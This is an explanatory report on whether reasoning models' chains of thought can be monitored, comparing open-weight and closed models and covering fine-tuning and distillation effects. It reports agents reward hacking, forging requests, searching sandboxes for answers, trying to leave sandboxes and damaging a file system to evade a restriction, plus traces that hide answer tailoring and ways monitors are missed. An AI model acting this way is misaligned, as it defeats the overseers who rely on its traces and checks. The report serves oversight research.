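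In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. This helped the monitor, especially when the first reasoning trace was short. It helped less when the monitor was shown only the model's reply to the follow-up and not the new trace. The models revealed less in their replies to the user than in the reasoning that preceded them.

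OpenAI charted results for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beside those for its own models, but drew no conclusion in the text about how the developers compare. Three models would be weak evidence for such a conclusion. The DeepSeek entry is also a small distilled model, so a low score could come from its size, its imperfect imitation of the original model, or the way DeepSeek trained that original.

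In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test sets and the code for calculating the score, but held back the tests that use private or restricted data. The accompanying program only simulates an evaluation with made-up model outputs, so users have to build the part that evaluates a real model. Even so, the release let other researchers apply OpenAI's tests to models that OpenAI had not covered.

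### Twelve open-weight models on the same tests

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of the released evaluations on twelve open-weight models. The monitor saw the trace and some context but not the final answer. The models hardly differed on three of the tests. Nearly all scored 0.9 or more when the cue was a stored memory about the user that could sway a recommendation, and when the monitor had to identify the steps in a physics solution. On Scruples, where a user suggests a wrong moral judgement, none scored above 0.22, and OpenAI's own models had also done very badly. Scores varied much more on the other three tests, which the table shows along with the physics test. Higher scores are better throughout.

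| Model | Developer | Answer hints | Deliberate errors | Missing chart | Physics steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.20 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.49 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.14 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
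| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 0.46 ± 0.34 | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Moonshot | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.38 ± 0.38 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 0.57 ± 0.19 | 0.04 ± 0.14 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.42 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
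| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.12 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Nvidia | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |

The missing-chart test covers the behavior closest to misconduct. The model gets a question about a chart it hasn't been given, and the monitor has to predict whether the model will give a misleading answer or acknowledge that the chart is missing. The two participants' models have the lowest scores of the twelve, though R1-0528 and Qwen3.6-27B are within the margin of error of OpenAI's model. On answer hints, six of the ten outside models score above both participants' models and three score below both.

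Scores differ as much within a single company as between companies. DeepSeek's score on answer hints fell from 0.73 with V3.2 to 0.18 with V4-Pro, a drop well beyond the error margins. Its score on deliberate errors barely changed, which suggests that V4's traces did not become less informative in general. DeepSeek changed its training method between R1 and V4, but the test cannot show whether that caused the drop. Alibaba's two newest models have the opposite pattern, with high scores on answer hints and scores near zero on deliberate errors.

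### Cues that arrive through a tool

Much of what influences an agent comes from emails, files and search results, which a hint in the user's question represents poorly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues about what the user believes. In one scenario, a user wants help preparing to speak at a county meeting about resettling Afghan refugees. The cue might be a plain summary of the user's politics or a set of old messages from which the model has to infer them. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

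The team measured how often an answer followed the user's preference and the trace did not say that the model had decided to tailor it. If half of all answers follow the preference and the trace records the decision in 60% of those, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. On all 15 models, the rate was higher for tool results than for user messages, by 0.03 to 0.21. Among the five largest models, the gap ranged from 0.06 for GLM 5.2 to 0.17 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

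One published example comes from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose traces were never put under direct pressure, according to OpenAI. The model received old messages sympathetic to Afghan refugees. The trace contained a plan for "balanced" talking points, but the answer was a one-sided guide to arguing for the grant. When the messages leaned conservative, the answer argued the other side, and the trace still described the task as neutral. Gema and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

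DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lower unrecorded rate than GPT-OSS-120B in every condition and at every level of reasoning effort, although for tool results the differences were small and the error ranges overlapped. In the hardest condition, where the model had to infer a preference from a tool result, V4 Pro scored 0.247 at its lower effort setting. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, where John Schulman, who endorsed the position paper, worked, also scored 0.247.

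Yet V4-Pro had done far worse than GPT-OSS-120B on answer hints. The two studies use different cues and different denominators. The unrecorded rate covers every run with a cue, so a model that seldom follows cues gets a good result even if its trace rarely mentions them. OpenAI's score covers only questions where the cue changed the answer.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the trace helped a monitor that already had the final answer. They tested the largest model from each of eight families, using a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as the monitor. The score is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen tailored answer as more tailored than one that isn't, so 0.5 is guesswork. With the trace, the monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73. The trace added 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini,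 gained slightly more from the trace, 0.020 to 0.027 in all four conditions.

This is a much smaller benefit than OpenAI found. One reason may be that tailoring an answer to someone's politics takes little reasoning, so the model doesn't need to work it out in writing. The answer also shows which side it takes. The case for monitoring traces is strongest when a task requires long reasoning and the final action looks innocent, and these scenarios meet neither condition.

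### Asking a model to alter its own trace

For its March 2026 controllability study, OpenAI built CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as adding a given word to every sentence. The 13 models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. The traces often included a statement that the model was breaking the instruction, but the model continued to break it.

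In two families of open-weight models, larger models controlled their reasoning traces somewhat better. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. One 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of its control score during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

Van Deventer and colleagues gave eight such instructions to their twelve models and found much more control in some of them. GLM-5.2 scored 0.81 at avoiding the first person and 0.57 at leaving out a given word, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.02 and 0.18. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 0.88 at reasoning in Spanish but only 0.03 at leaving out a word. These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's 15.4%, because Van Deventer and colleagues gave partial credit on most instructions and took most of their questions from easier benchmarks, which probably led to shorter traces.

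GLM-5.2's traces were about as easy to monitor as those of the other models in the table, although its results might seem worrying because leaving something out is closer to hiding a plan than writing in Spanish is. Across the twelve models, those better at leaving things out tended to show fewer of their steps on the physics test, while those better at adding text or changing style tended to show more. But all twelve physics scores are between 0.87 and 0.96, so a small error could change their order.

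Low scores may also understate how much control a model has. Qwen3-32B begins almost every trace with "Okay", which breaks an instruction to write in capitals or to start each sentence with a set word. When Van Deventer and colleagues blocked its usual opening words, its average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254. A model could also keep its usual opening and mislead a monitor by leaving something out later, and neither set of tests measures whether it would.

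### Why the scores do not rank developers

On this evidence, outside developers' models are not generally less monitorable than participants' models. But the comparison is narrow because participants usually hide the raw traces of their strongest models, which leaves GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B to represent OpenAI and Google. The tests suggest that the two groups' open-weight models overlap in monitorability. They do not settle whether DeepSeek's best model is easier to monitor than OpenAI's best closed one.

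Even the comparison among open-weight models is uneven, because they range from 27 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters and a larger model can do more work per token without writing it down. When OpenAI studied the effect of size, it trained a family of models on the same data and compared them at equal capability. Neither Van Deventer's team nor Gema's matches models in this way. Task difficulty also affects the comparison. A small model may have to write out every step of a question that a large model answers almost at once. The small model then looks more monitorable, although the large one might write just as much on a harder question.

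Distillation makes it harder to tell whose training a score reflects. V4, or the small Qwen model in OpenAI's suite, could have picked up a habit of leaving out hints from its teacher model. Reasoning effort can also affect the score. Going from medium to high effort cut GPT-OSS-120B's unrecorded rate by 0.049 to 0.117, which is more than the gap between that model and V4 Pro in some conditions. Going to maximum effort made no clear difference to V4 Pro.

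The judge is another source of error. Gema and colleagues had two language models grade every trace. GPT-5.6-Luna found more statements of intent than Claude Haiku 4.5 for all 15 models, and the two judges ranked the models in a slightly different order. For these reasons, the team gives more weight to differences within a model, such as between tool results and user messages, than to differences between model families.

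### Disagreement over what to measure

OpenAI's way of filtering questions creates a problem for any ranking because it counts a question only if the cue changes that particular model's answers. Two models taking the same test are therefore in effect scored on different questions, and a model that resists hints may have very few questions left. Van Deventer and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. In about 70% of the draws for the deliberate-errors test, at least one of the twelve models had no usable questions. The near-zero scores of the two newer Qwen models on that test should therefore not be read as evidence of concealment.

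It is also unclear how well success on these tests carries over to real misbehaviour, since a monitor that can spot a hint or name a theorem might still miss sabotage. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may lack realism, that models may recognise them as tests, and that it does not know how well the neutral tests predict real failures. It adds that as models misbehave less often in tests, monitors will have less misbehaviour to detect. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* uses nine tasks chosen because the trace omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Both language-model monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them.

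Some researchers would do without a monitor altogether. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure how much a model's answer depends on its trace. They take the probability p that the model gives its answer after its own trace, and the probability q that it gives the same answer when told not to write one. They call the result necessity:

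N = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, N is about 0.91, which means the model relied heavily on the trace. If p and q are equal, N is zero, and the trace may be a justification added after the model had already reached its answer. Two related measures replace the trace with other text. The first uses a paraphrase, which should make little difference unless the original wording contains a code. The second uses reasoning about an unrelated problem, which should make a large difference. The team checked all three measures on models it had deliberately trained to reason badly.

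These measures suit open-weight models because they require probabilities that developers' paid interfaces often do not provide. Anyone could apply them to a new DeepSeek or Qwen release without relying on a second model's judgement. But they only show that the trace affects the answer, which could be true of every line even if nothing in the trace would alert a reader to what the model is going to do.

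The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that the industry develop standards for measuring monitorability. Scores from different developers would be comparable only if such a standard fixed the wording of the cues, the monitor, the reasoning effort and the rule for discarding questions. OpenAI's suite is only partly public, and other researchers choose their own monitors and cut-offs, so a developer that has not committed to the norm could publish a score today that looks good or bad for reasons unrelated to how it trained its model.

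## What publishing reasoning traces adds to oversight

Researchers can repeat one another's monitorability tests only if they can all read the raw reasoning traces. Open-weight developers give that access to anyone, while the companies behind the norm mostly keep the raw traces of their strongest models to themselves. A developer that never endorsed the norm can therefore still strengthen it by releasing an open-weight model, provided someone uses the traces.

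### What outsiders can check

*Lie to Me* found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints about twice as often as Anthropic had reported. One possible reason is that the hosted version of R1 changed between the two tests. Researchers can rule out that explanation by downloading the weights, because two teams using the same file and settings are testing the same model. They can't do this with a closed model, which its developer may update or withdraw at any time.

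Open traces also let outsiders compare one version of a model with the next. Van Deventer's team found the sharp drop in DeepSeek's answer-hint score between V3.2 and V4-Pro without the company's help. Outsiders would probably learn of a similar drop between two closed models only if the developer ran the test and published the result.

Some questions about reasoning models can't be studied without the raw text of their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares what open-weight models write while thinking with what they then tell the user. Suppose a model follows a planted hint but doesn't mention the hint in its answer. It may have discussed the hint in its trace, or it may never have written about it. A monitor that reads the trace could catch only the first case, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell which happened.

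Comparing stages of training is harder, because most releases contain only the finished model. To test whether DeepSeek's harmlessness reward made R1's traces less revealing, a researcher would need a copy of the model from just before that stage of training. A few projects are more open. *Lie to Me* singles out OLMo, which also discloses its training data and procedures.

Researchers were slow to use the access they had. According to *Lie to Me*, published in March 2026, earlier work on faithfulness covered almost only proprietary models or a single open-weight family, usually DeepSeek's. By then, many developers had released open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Surveys had catalogued the models' designs and training methods but had not considered whether their traces were faithful.

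### Who reads the trace once a model is in use

Research on published reasoning traces can reveal a general weakness in a model, but it doesn't stop a particular agent from deleting someone's files. Preventing that requires a person or program that reads the trace while the agent is working and can intervene.

Reading traces at scale takes work even when the monitor makes few mistakes. In the system card for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged 0.04% of answers for fairly harmless reasons, such as when the model defined a word although its trace had noted that the user might mean a different one. At that rate, a service that produces a million answers a day would have 400 such flags to sort through, in addition to the serious ones.

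A developer that hosts its own model is in the best position to use reasoning traces for oversight. It handles every request, so it can run a monitor on every trace, stop a response partway through and suspend accounts. It also has reason to, since regulators and the press will blame it for what its service does. Still, these safeguards can be weak. DeepSeek has reported that its model is easier to jailbreak (to trick into breaking its safety rules) than comparable models, and that a separate "risk control system" makes up for this. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes tests on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. The testers still obtained instructions for making drugs and explosives, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier.

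Downloaded weights also don't include safeguards of this kind. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that operators of an earlier generation of Chinese models applied keyword filters to the chatbots they ran in China, and that researchers could avoid these filters by using the copies of the models on Hugging Face.

Many people use open-weight models through a third-party host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The reasoning trace passes through those servers, so the host could monitor it as effectively as the developer could. But the host has less reason to, because it competes on price and running a second model to read every trace would add to its costs. Some customers may also have chosen the host because they expect it not to look at their data. If the model is working as an agent on a customer's computer, the host sees the commands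 the model writes but may not see what they do.

That customer is often better placed to monitor the agent and has more to lose if it goes wrong. Open models have an advantage here because a business that rents access to DeepSeek's model from a third-party host can get the full trace and run its own monitor, whereas a customer of a closed model may get only a summary.

When a model runs on a private machine, only the person running it can monitor it. A company that lets an agent edit its code has good reason to read the traces, since the company would suffer any damage. Someone who uses the same model to break into other people's systems has no reason to switch on a monitor that would report the attack. Open traces can therefore help careful users catch a misbehaving model, but they do little to stop deliberate misuse.

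If researchers later find that a model's traces hide something important, the developer can fix its own service but not the copies that others have downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a precedent. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and although the model was eventually withdrawn, it still circulates widely. Meinhardt and colleagues describe growing use of Chinese open-weight models around the world, including in the United States, so many copies are running where their developers can't monitor or change them.

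### Why closed developers hide raw traces

Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's 2024 explanation of why it would not show users o1's raw traces. One reason was that the traces were unfiltered. OpenAI thought it might later want to check them for signs that the model was manipulating a user, so it did not train them to follow company policy or please users. ChatGPT users got summaries instead.

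DeepSeek applied a harmlessness reward to R1's visible traces, which gives this argument some support. But OpenAI itself released gpt-oss with raw traces and no such reward, and that counts against it. The argument also doesn't justify denying access to independent researchers, because a company could show summaries to the public and raw traces to a few vetted outsiders. This would create much less pressure to make the traces presentable.

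OpenAI also named competitive advantage as a factor. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* connects this to distillation. A rival that collects a model's answers to 10,000 hard mathematics problems can train its own model to give those answers, but the examples contain little about how to solve other problems. If the rival also has the traces, each example includes a worked solution that may run to thousands of words. A company can therefore make its model harder to copy by showing less of this text.

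OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. If the accusation is true, hiding the raw traces did not prevent distillation, although it may have made distillation less effective. Anthropic has made similar accusations on a larger scale. The essayist Gwern's link collection, *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, lists a 2026 Anthropic post about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and puts the total at more than 16 million conversations through more than 24,000 fake accounts. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic also warned in May 2026 that large-scale distillation could help Chinese laboratories narrow the gap with American models to a few months. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on chip exports to China, so its claims need independent confirmation, but they show why closed developers are unlikely to publish raw traces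 voluntarily.

A company that hides its models' reasoning traces may still monitor them closely. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated review of the code its agents write. A participant can therefore show the public less of its models' reasoning than DeepSeek does, while reading far more of it internally. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account of this monitoring. Summaries of the traces don't help them much, because another model writes them. If the raw trace contains "skip the failing tests" and the summary reads "fixing the test suite", someone who sees only the summary can't detect the difference.

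### What Chinese developers disclose about safety

The public can learn little from open weights about what a developer found when it tested its model. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese companies report such findings, covering 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result it could match to the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

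The 3.6% depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, SemiAnalysis included 116 research models as well as 741 intended for products, and didn't apply a flagship model's results to other sizes or versions. If a company releases one model in eight sizes and publishes safety tests only for the largest, that counts as one disclosure out of eight. The rule is reasonable, since a small model may behave differently from a large one, but it lowers the score of any company that releases many variants. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety and noted that companies may have run tests without publishing them.

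SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches, but nobody knows what share of all their releases would pass the same test. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results for dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding is harder to attribute to the way SemiAnalysis counted.

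Expert grades are the closest thing to a comparison between regions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first, and the three companies with failing grades were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. An earlier edition was harder on Chinese companies as a group, giving all of them some form of D and finding that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. That edition's reviewers did praise China's binding rules on incident reporting.

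SemiAnalysis counted results on jailbreak resistance, toxicity and privacy, among other things. A model could have good published results on all of these even if its developer had not said whether its traces were useful for monitoring.

Chinese companies' technical papers contain more about what their agents do. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that agents frequently attempted reward hacking during reinforcement learning or accidentally crashed their environments. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives details. DeepSeek trains its agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from other systems. Some agents searched the sandbox for leftover answers or tried to forge user requests, and others looked for existing solutions online. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction damaged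 the file system and forced it to shut down.

Huang and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's final output can't reliably establish whether it solved the task as intended, which is also a central argument for monitoring reasoning traces. The countermeasures they describe, however, limit which files, communication channels and websites an agent can reach. These limits can block an unintended solution, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might reveal the plan before the agent acts, even if nobody had thought to block it.

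Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), compared what Chinese laboratories disclosed in their technical papers in 2026. All of them were dealing with reward hacking. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers elsewhere. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. In a study by Alibaba, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. The study didn't measure whether any attempt succeeded. Colville found no report of a Chinese model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside system.

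He considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming of these companies and MiniMax the most opaque. MiniMax has been candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but neither it nor Moonshot has said whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, and the model went straight to the code-sharing site GitHub.

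Governments have also filled some gaps. Z.ai published no results on cyberattack benchmarks for GLM-5.2, so CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests. It concluded that the model's cyber capabilities were probably the strongest of any open-weight model at its release, though they were well below those of the best closed American models. China's state-linked CAICT has tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports.

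The published record is limited, but much of it exists because these companies publish papers and weights. DeepSeek voluntarily disclosed that its agents had tried to forge requests, which gives other developers specific problems to look for in their own training. Independent researchers have also used Chinese models in many of the experiments that document bad behaviour. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that Reuters identified at least 20 such studies and evaluations since 2025 and found no evidence that an agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own.

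Colville objects that companies, and the officials above them, decide what goes into a technical paper. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and announced that future findings would go through state databases. American disclosure has also been slow. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack by OpenAI's agents, was the first to tell the public about it, and an OpenAI executive told an Australian inquiry that the company should have informed the government sooner about another intrusion, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

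Open weights also don't include the traces that agents wrote during training, which would be the best evidence of whether DeepSeek's agents stated their plans before they cheated. Outsiders can try to recreate the situation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and other models in a hardened sandbox, on coding tasks hard enough to encourage cheating, and analyses the record of each run. But these runs show how the finished model behaves, and training may already have changed what it writes down.

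## What fine-tuning does to the reasoning of a released model

People often use a different model from the one the developer tested and documented. Companies and hobbyists retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, and the resulting derivative models may reason differently from the original or stop reasoning in writing at all. Alibaba's Qwen3 family is a useful example because researchers have made most of the usual changes to its smaller versions.

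The simplest way to remove a model's reasoning traces needs no training. Qwen3 has a switch that turns them off, and a business that pays for every token has an obvious reason to use it. Other people remove the traces permanently. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes a version that gives faster and less restricted answers, which the researcher released for research and commercial use. In both cases, whoever makes the change at least knows that the traces are gone.

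### Training on answers alone

A company that wants Qwen3-8B to answer chemistry questions will usually have a file of questions and good answers, without reasoning traces. To test the effect of training on such data, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry answers that included an explanation but no separate trace. Every 100 training steps, they checked whether each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace before answering.

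Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B both stopped doing so entirely on chemistry questions, while their accuracy kept improving, to between 50% and 57%.

The cause is how the training text represents the missing trace. Qwen3's standard format puts an empty block before the answer, with an opening marker followed directly by a closing one, so every example teaches the model to close the block at once. Leaving the block out instead teaches the model to skip it. Neither format preserves valid traces in every model. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions when trained with the empty block and on none when trained without it, even though its default format leaves the block out.

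The damage also spread to subjects outside the fine-tuning data. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace only 60% of the time after fine-tuning, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time with a valid trace, which implies about 53% without one. The model could still reason well but did so less often. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would see a somewhat weaker model and have no reason to suspect that two in five answers lacked a valid trace.

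A simple remedy is to leave the empty block out of the error that training tries to reduce, so that training doesn't teach the model to produce it. This preserved most of Qwen3-8B's traces in mathematics and coding. Adding traces written by a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, also worked for Qwen3-8B but failed for Olmo-3-7B, which then wrote valid traces on only 22% of the mathematics problems. In this study, a "valid" trace only has to be present and complete, so even the successful remedies might preserve traces that are useless to a monitor.

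Some people who modify released models avoid further training by merging, or averaging the weights of two versions of a model. They might merge a chemistry version with a coding version in the hope of getting both skills. If one version has stopped writing reasoning traces, averaging does nothing to ensure that the merged model will write them. Twist and colleagues did not test merged models, so their figures don't show how often merged models would still write traces.

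### Rewards that ignore the trace

A company whose tasks have checkable answers can use reinforcement learning instead. If it rewards only the output, it follows the norm's advice against direct pressure on the reasoning trace, but the trace can still change along with the answers. For example, if the company rewards replies that sound confident, doubt will also become rarer in the traces, because traces that express doubt more often lead to hedged replies, which earn less reward.

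*Monitorability as a Free Gift* measures such changes when the reward covers only accuracy and format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and scored their monitorability on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two models, training on mathematics raised monitorability by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on instruction-following tasks raised it by 0.17 and then by another 0.03. When Qwen3-4B was trained only on science, its traces became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on coding questions and on tests for deliberate errors.

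Someone who fine-tunes a released model can raise its monitorability by adding instruction-following tasks. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Qwen3-4B's monitorability score peaked at 0.542 after training on a mixture without these tasks, but reached 0.639 when a round of them followed. The study attributes such gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning trace. A higher score on planted hints may therefore overstate how much a monitor would learn about a long calculation. Monitorability also has to be tested separately from accuracy, because in some subjects it fell as accuracy rose.

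### Shorter traces to cut the bill

Written reasoning costs time and money, so many companies train models to do less of it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried three methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using competition mathematics as the training material. ThinkPrune cuts each output off at a fixed length and scores what remains. L1 states a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward the further the model misses it. The third method, from Moonshot, compares each output with others that the model wrote for the same problem:

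length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

If the outputs range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct one earns +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 3,000 and −0.5 at 5,000, before weighting. A wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. Because outputs are scored relative to each other, the reward still favours shorter ones even when all are already short.

The team measured faithfulness by how much a model's trace helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. If the predictors are right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the trace has closed 12 of the 40 percentage points between 60% and perfect accuracy, for a score of 30%. This score fell in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter traces did not always score lower. Moonshot's method cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

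Most of the losses occurred because the models with shortened reasoning more often gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, which no explanation can make up for. Before training, Olmo3-7B decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely by blood glucose, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 at a medium length, the traces still put glucose first, but the answers followed it much less reliably, and the score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Anyone relying on those traces would expect more consistent answers than the model gives.

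Monitorability held up better. In tests of whether a model had adjusted its answer to the user's views, no shortened model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. This may be because one sentence is enough to mention someone's politics. Scores fell further on medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as that most colleagues favour answer A. At L1's shortest setting, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B often left the remark out of its trace, while Qwen3-4B tended to include it but present it as agreement with a clinical argument, so the monitor had no reason to treat the remark as the cause of the answer.

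The best predictor of these losses was how much training had shortened a model's traces, rather than their final length, so a customer who receives only the shortened model can't judge the loss from the length of its traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite mixed earlier evidence. MacDermott and others found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to get round it by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and others found that a length penalty reduced monitorability on toy tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents on complex tasks, where hidden plans would matter most.

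### What a student copies from its teacher

Distillation lets a company get some of a large model's skill for the price of a small one, and the two models often come from different developers. FriendliAI, which hosts models, lists a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model distilled from DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a score of 90.53% on 1,500 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

A student model readily picks up the style of its teacher's reasoning traces. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a Qwen3-8B base model trained on R1's traces branched off into alternative approaches as often as R1 does, which may keep it from reaching correct answers. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that students reproduced their teachers' long traces but not the policy that made the teachers reason at length. The students needed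 about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they started from.

A monitor would have a more serious problem if a student model cited evidence its answer didn't depend on. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distilled a larger Qwen3 model into Qwen3-4B by on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used for V4. The task was to answer questions about scientific papers. They then edited the passage that settled each question so that the paper supported a different answer, and asked again.

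Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%. But among the questions each model had answered correctly, the share on which it kept the old answer after the paper was edited rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. The share of relevant claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%. The rate of keeping the old answer rose by about 20 percentage points where the student had most strongly favoured that answer without seeing the paper, and by about 5 points where it had favoured it least.

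Xu and colleagues largely prevented this by showing the teacher which passage mattered. The student then gave the old answer after the edit only 14.8% of the time, and accuracy rose to 60.6%, but someone has to mark the passage in every paper first. The experiment tested the student's answers, not whether a monitor could tell from the trace that the student was ignoring the paper. Even so, if a model often keeps its answer after the evidence has changed, a trace that repeats the paper's evidence is weaker proof of what decided the answer.

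Fine-tuning can also improve a trace. *Lie to Me* cites work by Wang and others in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between a model's stated and actual reasons. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a frozen copy of the model receives extra information that encourages it to explain how it used a cue or why it rejected one. The model then learns to write such traces without that information. Such training could instead teach a model to write traces that look monitorable while leaving it able to hide things. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) requires its own method to avoid this but concedes that no training objective can guarantee it.

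### The censorship that did not transfer

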